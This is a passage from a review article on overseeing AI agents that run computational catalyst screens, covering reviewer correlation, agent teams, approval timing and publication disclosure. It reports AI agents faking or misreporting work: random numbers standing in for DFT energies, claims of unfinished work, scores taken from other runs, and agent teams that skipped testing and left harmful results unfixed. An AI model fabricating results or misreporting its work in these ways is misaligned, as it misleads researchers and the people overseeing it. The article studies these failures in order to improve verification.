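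False alarms also occur, but that benchmark did not measure them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI-assisted check of conference papers. The check's organizers had to withdraw a claim that one result was wrong because the check had compared running times in different units. If an agent objects to a result, the calculation should therefore be repeated before anyone removes the candidate.

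A reviewer built on the same model as the agent is likely to share the agent's blind spots, because their training data has the same gaps. The reviewer may also find the agent's argument convincing because it would have made the same argument.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* reviewers make errors with an average correlation *r*, they are worth about

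effective reviewers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent reviewers. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Sentence pairs can be ambiguous, and errors in reading a DFT log may be more or less correlated than errors in judging them. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect with ten other judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two copies of one model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A reviewer model from another company is therefore worth using,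 but its approval should count for much less than an independent second opinion.

Checking a language model's work against a different kind of evidence adds more than having another model review it. A DFT calculation, a distance between atoms measured by fixed code, and a person looking at the structure are all unlikely to repeat the language model's mistake.

### An internal reviewer in a catalyst study

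CatMaster is an agent system that takes a catalyst study from a plain-English request to a finished manuscript, which another of its agents then reviews. In *Toward Autonomous Computational Catalysis Research via Agentic Systems*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the DREAMS developers, asked it to design a catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Each candidate was a single metal atom held by four neighboring atoms, usually nitrogen, in a sheet of carbon. The agent could change the metal and replace nearby atoms with other elements.

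The agent first screened 29 structures with a learned potential. Adding phosphorus near the metal atom looked like the most effective change, and a cobalt site with phosphorus was one of two priorities for further checks. The agent then ran DFT on 35 structures, which showed that this site held carbon monoxide too tightly to release it easily. Sites with boron, and one with extra nitrogen, looked better.

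CatMaster wrote a manuscript based on the DFT results, and the internal reviewer rejected it. The reviewer objected that the energy calculations left out the surrounding water and free-energy corrections, and that the learned potential had large errors. CatMaster asked for more computing resources, and a person approved a second phase. The agent retrained the potential on its DFT results, which reduced the average energy error from 150 to 12 meV per atom. It then used the potential to choose more candidates for DFT and added the missing corrections. In the final ranking, the most demanding electrochemical step at the three best sites required 0.015, 0.062 and 0.080 eV.

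The internal review clearly improved the study, but the DFT calculations had already reversed the hypothesis about phosphorus before the reviewer saw the manuscript. This supports using DFT to check the candidates a learned potential ranks highest, whether or not an agent reviews the report.

The reviewer also worked from the manuscript and, like the rest of the system in this study, ran on GPT-5.4. A careful reader could have raised the same objections from the text. The reviewer would not have seen that a molecule was upside down in a structure file. The final order is uncertain too, because the three values differ by only 0.065 eV, far less than the usual uncertainty of adsorption energies. This was a single case, and the system was not run without the reviewer for comparison.

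People were most useful for checking geometry. When CatMaster rebuilt atomic models from four published studies, some of its first versions had the wrong surface termination or slab size, and it needed one or two rounds of human correction. In a study of reactions on copper, more than half of 43 DFT searches for reaction paths failed to converge. Wang, Chen and colleagues inspected some of the inputs and found that several paths were wrong from the start. In one, a molecule that should only have moved across the surface broke apart. They note that people recognize such faults at a glance in a three-dimensional view, whereas an agent has to work them out from coordinates.

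### Why agents in teams check less

CatMaster and DREAMS divide the work among several agents, which creates another risk. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on software tasks that had two conflicting goals. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both on the test data. The team had a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

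With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task therefore did not predict how a team would do on the other.

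Diffusion of responsibility is the main explanation for the sepsis results. Each programmer finished its own part, and often none of them ran the complete program on real data. Team agents that saw harmful results were also less likely to fix them than agents working alone. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it. They only observed these behaviors and didn't assign them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The same behaviors explained only 16 percent of the gap in the news task.

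They also tested ways to close the gap:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's parts, or the manager reviews them | No reliable improvement |
| The same reviews with instructions to consider the whole system's safety | No reliable improvement |
| Group chat | Partial improvement for two models on the sepsis task |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
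| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole system | Large improvement on the sepsis task for some models, uneven elsewhere |
| Safety specification and responsible agent together | The most reliable |

The responsible agent could change any file, no matter who had written it. It helped mainly by getting the complete program tested and repaired. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. In a separate test on business proposals, a similar combination also worked best.

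All the agents were Claude models and none of the tasks involved materials, but a team of agents running a materials screen could fail in the same way. If one agent builds a slab, another relaxes it and a third subtracts the energies, each can do its part without anyone comparing the final adsorption energy with a known value. One agent should therefore be responsible for the whole result. It should run a well-known material through every step, using a written specification of what counts as a valid energy.

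Letting that agent edit any file is riskier in a screen, because it might change the settings of one calculation but not those of related calculations. Letting it stop the ranking and require reruns would be safer, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version.

### Approval during the run or review at the end

A person can approve certain steps before the agent continues, or let it finish and review everything afterwards. Early approval makes the most sense for decisions that affect many calculations, such as the choice of gas reference or the next family of materials to search. Review at the end can find a mistake in such a decision, but someone then has to repeat the work.

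Eigner and colleagues limit human decisions to four points. A person sets the claims and acceptance conditions before the run, then checks how the system interpreted ambiguous claims, decides what to do about each mismatch, and confirms doubtful entries in the record of who decided what. They tried the automatic part on a small mathematical example but have not measured whether the four decisions catch more errors.

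Some practical experience supports the opposite view. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the researchers' earlier tools required them to check each result before the work moved on, so the agents mostly waited for them. Without these checks, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had. But in one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week, so removing the approvals had moved the human work to the end. Most of the output was also theoretical, with no long queue of simulations that an early mistake could ruin.

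Review at the end is also weaker when the reviewer sees only the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs, for instance about whether coffee is healthy. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one, and the two groups tended to reach different, often opposite, conclusions. Three reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged each of 40 reports without knowing that an agent had written it. A majority found no major error in 31 of them (78 percent). An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of the full set of 160 reports.

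The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis, since the bias came from which models the agents tried and which result they chose to report. A screen has the same problem when an agent tries several surfaces and strains for each material and reports the version that meets the target. A reviewer needs the log of every attempt to see this. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an evaluation of two automated research systems in which the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect faults that were easy to overlook in the finished papers.

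No study has compared the two approaches on a catalyst screen, but the evidence favors a few early approvals followed by a thorough review at the end. A person should approve the settings, references, target range and structure filters before the campaign starts. The agent should stop after a pilot of about a dozen materials, some with known values. After that, it should ask only before making a change that alters computed energies or abandoning a whole family of materials. While it waits, it can continue calculations that don't depend on the answer.

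Each approval request should state the physical consequence of the change. "Raise the cutoff for three slabs, which makes their energies incomparable with the other 37" is easier to judge than a changed line in an input file. The harness should also record how long each decision takes. If the time keeps falling while the reviewer approves nearly everything, the reviewer is probably approving out of habit, and the group should request fewer approvals or bring in another reviewer.

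## What a published screen should disclose

### A catalyst paper with random numbers in its code

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper, and AI systems did most of the reviewing. In Submission 295, *LLM-Driven Discovery of High-Entropy Catalysts via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lin, Yin and Guo (2026) describe a catalyst screen in which GPT-4 proposed more than 250 alloys, most of them mixtures of five metals, for oxygen evolution. They report that 82 percent were stable, meaning within 50 meV per atom of the most stable combination of competing materials. The best alloy had an overpotential of 0.285 V.

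Agents4Science published audits of the code submitted to the conference. Its *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, written by the AI agent Claude Code, rated the risk as critical. The program generated formation energies by adding a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to −0.5, when it should have read them from DFT calculations. It also drew each alloy's distance from stability at random. The program could write input files for DFT software, but the only calculations it ran used a crude approximation meant for testing. The code did not calculate overpotentials, and the figures used existing data files that it could not have generated.

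The random numbers do not explain the published results either. One function drew the distance from stability evenly between 0 and 200 meV per atom, so about 25 percent of alloys would have passed the 50 meV test. The main program used a different range, in which about 50 percent would have passed. With 250 alloys, chance would change these shares by only a few percentage points, far too little to reach the published 82 percent. The audit therefore shows that the supplied code could not have produced the results, but it does not show where they came from. Claude Code listed manual calculation, other code and fabrication as possibilities. The paper also points to a public archive whose files have different names from the audited ones and include a folder of DFT results. Complete output files for the best alloys would largely settle where the results came from.

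Claude Code also made two mistakes. It treated numbers with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, although Python normally prints calculated values that way. It also concluded from an oddly placed import statement that nobody had ever run the program, but the statement works if someone runs the file directly. Neither mistake affects the main finding, which readers can confirm from the few lines of code quoted in the audit.

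A specialist could have questioned the paper without seeing any code. It reports an overpotential of 0.285 V, well below the usual minimum of 0.37 V, and a table gives 0.362 V for the full system over five runs. If 0.362 V is an average, the typical alloy was also below that minimum, which is true of very few surfaces. The paper claims a 25 percent improvement over iridium oxide, which implies a baseline of 0.38 V, but elsewhere it gives the baseline as 0.32 V, which would make the improvement 11 percent. One figure relates activity to the adsorption energy of NOH, a molecule that plays no part in oxygen evolution. These are reasons to ask for the calculations, but a reader can't tell from them whether any were done.

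It is unclear whether the conference accepted the paper. Lin and colleagues list the conference as the place of publication, which suggests acceptance, but the conference also made rejected submissions public. According to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), authors received decisions on 5 October. The audit is dated nine days later, so it can't have influenced the decision. Agents4Science did not let authors respond to reviews. The version Lin and colleagues posted in March 2026 repeats the 82 percent and the 0.285 V without mentioning the audit.

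The paper already contained the kind of disclosure that many journals would ask for. Lin and colleagues stated that Claude Code wrote most of the code and that people tested and corrected it. In the conference's checklist, they answered "Yes" when asked whether their data and code were enough to reproduce the main results. They also answered "Yes" when asked whether people had reviewed the AI-generated content, but cited DFT calculations and a stability analysis, neither of which is a review by a person. Such a checklist records what the researchers believe or intend, so readers need the files to verify the answers.

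### How common the problem was

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used Claude Code to compare the numerical claims in 54 Agents4Science papers with the papers' code, and to run the code where reading it was not enough. Claude Code found at least one fabrication in 38 papers (70 percent), including 16 of the 27 accepted papers it checked. Another 21 accepted papers had no code available to check. *FABSCORE* counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as a fabrication, so the term includes honest bugs. Across the full set of 144 AI-written papers, the most common cause was replacing part of an experiment with a simulated or hard-coded value, as in submission 295.

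The conference's AI reviewers questioned only 14 percent of the 1,027 fabricated claims in these papers. The problems they noticed were usually contradictions within the text, and they rarely compared the text with the code.

Chen and colleagues had people check the findings for 30 papers, and these reviewers confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 findings. Codex, running the same procedure on the same papers, had 270 findings confirmed and 67 false alarms. Nobody measured how many fabrications Claude Code missed, but the number may be large. Unless Codex divided the papers into more claims, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications.

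Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213 lists a bug in the evaluation code and missing data, while in another Agents4Science audit, of a survey analysis, Claude Code found no evidence of fabrication. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, Claude Code objected that the program called models that did not exist, but one of them was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. An auditing agent may lack information about software newer than its training data, so authors need a chance to reply before anyone acts on an audit.

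More recent agents seem to fake results less blatantly, but their records are still poor. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems, and 114 of their 135 submissions failed its integrity checks. Only two submissions contained hard-coded results, but in 90 the paper and the code disagreed, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Almost all (128) lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the tests or a log of attempted work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed the same submissions and found that the best agent, astra-6, had no mismatches between code and paper, while six others had them in 56 to 84 percent of checks. The tasks differ from those at Agents4Science, so the comparison over time is only rough.

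### The A-Lab dispute

An earlier dispute shows what readers can do when they have the underlying data. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders to make compounds predicted by computation, then uses software to identify each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. The paper reports that the lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

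Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each product and concluded in 2024 that none was new. They argued that the automated analysis of diffraction patterns was too unreliable to identify the compounds. They also objected that the predictions gave every element its own positions in the crystal. Similar elements often share positions in real crystals, so many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

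Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They gave up the broad claim of novelty, and the title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They reanalysed the patterns themselves by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. Independent reviewers checked this analysis. Szymanski and colleagues also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. If it no longer counts as a target, the success rate falls from 71 to 63 percent.

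The critics could examine each product because the original paper came with diffraction data. The files that Claude Code audited for submission 295 contained no completed DFT runs, so nobody could have re-examined its energies. The dispute also shows why a screen should define words like "new", "stable" and "hit". A material missing from one database may have been in the literature for decades.

### What to disclose

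Each item in this list would help a reader find a particular kind of error.

| What to disclose | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Model and harness versions, with the dates of the run | A known fault in one version, or a check that was switched off |
| All prompts, instructions and notes | A mistaken target, like Catalyst-Agent's apparently reversed condition for nitrogen |
| Every input and output file, including starting and relaxed structures | Energies that no calculation produced, and molecules that detached or started upside down |
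| Settings taken from the outputs, with every change and the reason for it | Subtractions that mix cutoffs, corrections or magnetic states |
| Numbers of planned, failed, excluded and unread jobs | A ranking limited to the materials that were easy to calculate |
| Exclusion rules and target ranges, dated before the first result | Rules that someone adjusted to keep a favourite material |
| Every surface and modification tried for each material | A hit that is only the best of many attempts |
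| Anomalies, and what the agent or a person did about them | Warnings that the agent saw and ignored |
| What a person checked, and which files they opened | Approval based only on the agent's summary |
| Results that rest on a learned potential alone | Hits that a DFT calculation might overturn |

The input and output files matter most because they let a reader check several of the other items. *Computational materials agents* recommends recording software versions, file locations, auxiliary models and assumptions about computing resources, so that others can tell what the agent ran. A screen should also be published with a table that links each reported energy to its files, since the provenance record is of little use to readers if it stays on the group's cluster.

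A published screen should include the agent's log even if every calculation is repeatable. A company may withdraw the model, and the same model may make different choices on another run, so a reader can often repeat the calculations but not the decisions that led to them. The log also shows results that the agent left out. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an audit of AI-written papers found cases where the reported score came from a different run than the submitted code. All of these came from a system that tries many versions and shows the full history to the agent writing the paper. An agent that tries several strains on each surface could likewise report a result from a different run than the files it submits.

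Exclusion rules fixed in advance can still change, since an unexpected kind of anomaly may require a new filter halfway through the campaign. The group can deposit its plan in a public repository before the first job, then publish each later change with its date and its effect on the ranking. If a new filter removes twelve materials and adds two hits, the group should report both numbers along with the rest of the campaign tally.

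A statement about human review should also be specific. "The authors validated all results" could mean that someone looked at every structure or only read the final table. A more useful statement might be "One chemist opened the relaxed structures of all 20 finalists and 60 randomly chosen others, and rejected three." Readers need more evidence when an agent drafts the text. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the agent described a robustness check with 44 catalogued items that appeared nowhere in its code. An AI grader that never compared the report with the code gave the report full marks.

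The ranking itself should show how each energy was obtained, because readers often take the table and skip the methods. A column could label each energy "learned potential only", "single DFT energy" or "full DFT relaxation". For a learned potential, the group should also give the version, the training data and any output channel it selected, because the +U fault depends on these.

### What journals and repositories require

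Journal rules on AI mostly cover authorship and the use of language models. Under policies adopted in 2023, *Nature* does not accept a language model as an author and asks researchers to document its use in the methods section. *Science* asks for the name and version of the tool and the full prompt. Those details are enough for a single question to a chatbot, but the opening prompt covers only a small part of what happens when an agent takes hundreds of steps. The equivalent disclosure for an agent would be its complete log.

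Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, write that researchers often hide how they use AI, and that journals and conferences prohibit AI co-authors. They recommend that journals adopt a more detailed checklist like the one at their conference, where authors estimated the share of human and AI work in four stages, from the hypothesis to the manuscript. This would help readers judge who did the work, but it would not have exposed the problem in submission 295, because none of the 13 questions in the two checklists attached to that submission is about failed or excluded calculations.

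Data repositories come closer to providing the disclosure a screen needs. NOMAD, a public repository for materials calculations, stores raw input and output files from many DFT programs and automatically extracts the functional, settings and energies. Lin and colleagues drew on NOMAD for their database and praised its records for letting others verify the quality of a calculation. Their own results would also benefit from such records. But a repository contains only what its users upload, so it cannot show that 21 jobs failed if the group deposits only the successful ones. It also does not require an agent's prompts or log.

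Two large studies of DFT reproducibility set a useful standard for settings. In 2016, Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 programs on crystals of 71 elements and found that recent programs and pseudopotentials gave nearly identical results with the same functional. In 2024, Emanuele Bosoni and colleagues extended the comparison to 960 crystals and 11 programs, using automated workflows that others can rerun. Both were research projects rather than publication rules, and they tested bulk crystals, not slabs with adsorbates. They checked whether different programs get the same results from the same equations, and did not assess an agent's choice of surface or its missing jobs.

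A group can meet its journal's AI policy, deposit its successful calculations and describe its settings correctly, and still leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the screen's ranking. Until journals ask for the rest, readers will depend on groups to volunteer it or referees to request it.

### What disclosure costs

Storage is manageable if the group is selective. If a campaign runs 2,000 DFT relaxations and each leaves 50 megabytes of text output, the total is 100 gigabytes, which compression would reduce considerably. Wavefunction files of one gigabyte each would add two terabytes, but few readers need them because anyone with the structure and settings can recompute them. The group could keep the text output and structures for every job, including failures, and the electron densities only for the shortlist.

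Agent logs may contain passwords, access keys or the full text of copyrighted papers. Researchers have to remove this material before publication and mark what they removed, so that readers can tell whether a gap in the log held a password or a result.

Software licences also limit what a group can share. The VASP licence prohibits users from publishing the pseudopotential files. The group can instead give each file's name, release and hash. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, which another licence holder can use to confirm that they have the same file. A reader without a VASP licence can repeat a calculation in Quantum ESPRESSO. The total energies will differ, but the adsorption energies should be close if the functional, corrections and structure are the same and both calculations are well converged.

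Few referees have time to open 2,000 output files, and many do not have access to a cluster. The disclosure should therefore present the important files first, starting with the shortlist, and include a script that recomputes the ranking from the raw energies. The script takes minutes to run and will expose arithmetic errors, missing values and energies that have no output file.

### Reruns by agents

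Agents could take over part of this checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a trial on 36 papers before publication. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist for each figure or table, including the expected running time and the uncertainty of the results. An agent then checked the code and ran experiments to compare their output with the paper's results. If a person approved the agent's objections, the authors could respond, and people decided whether each issue was resolved. This avoids two weaknesses of the audit of submission 295, which came after the decision and gave the authors no formal way to respond.

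Checking the energies of a catalyst screen's final candidates can take little computing. For example, 20 surfaces, each modelled bare and with each of three adsorbates, give 80 structures. If the group has deposited the relaxed structures, the agent can calculate one DFT energy for each without moving the atoms. A relaxation usually takes 50 to 400 such calculations, so checking all 80 structures usually takes less computing than two relaxations. These checks would expose invented energies, mixed settings and errors in subtraction. A few full relaxations from new starting positions would also test the structures. The calculations are worth running because reading alone exposed few of the problems in Huang's reproduction study.

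Rerunning the submitted code is a much weaker test than recalculating the energies independently. The program from submission 295 gets its formation energies from a random-number call, which rarely fails, so it could return a plausible value every time. Running it twice would reveal the problem by giving different values, unless the programmer had fixed the random seed, which would make the values match exactly. The agent should therefore start from the structures and settings in the paper and calculate the energies with its own tested tools.

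The agent's objections also need checking. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings (83 percent). The rest were wrong or unproven. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined objections to scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, while others arose from contradictory instructions. Clear descriptions of the intended calculation would prevent some of these false alarms.

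Chen and colleagues found long calculations difficult to rerun, and they will remain so. A journal could first ask for the relaxed structures and raw outputs of every shortlisted candidate, plus a tally of all jobs. An agent could then recalculate the shortlisted candidates' energies before acceptance, and an editor would send any mismatch to the authors before deciding what it means.
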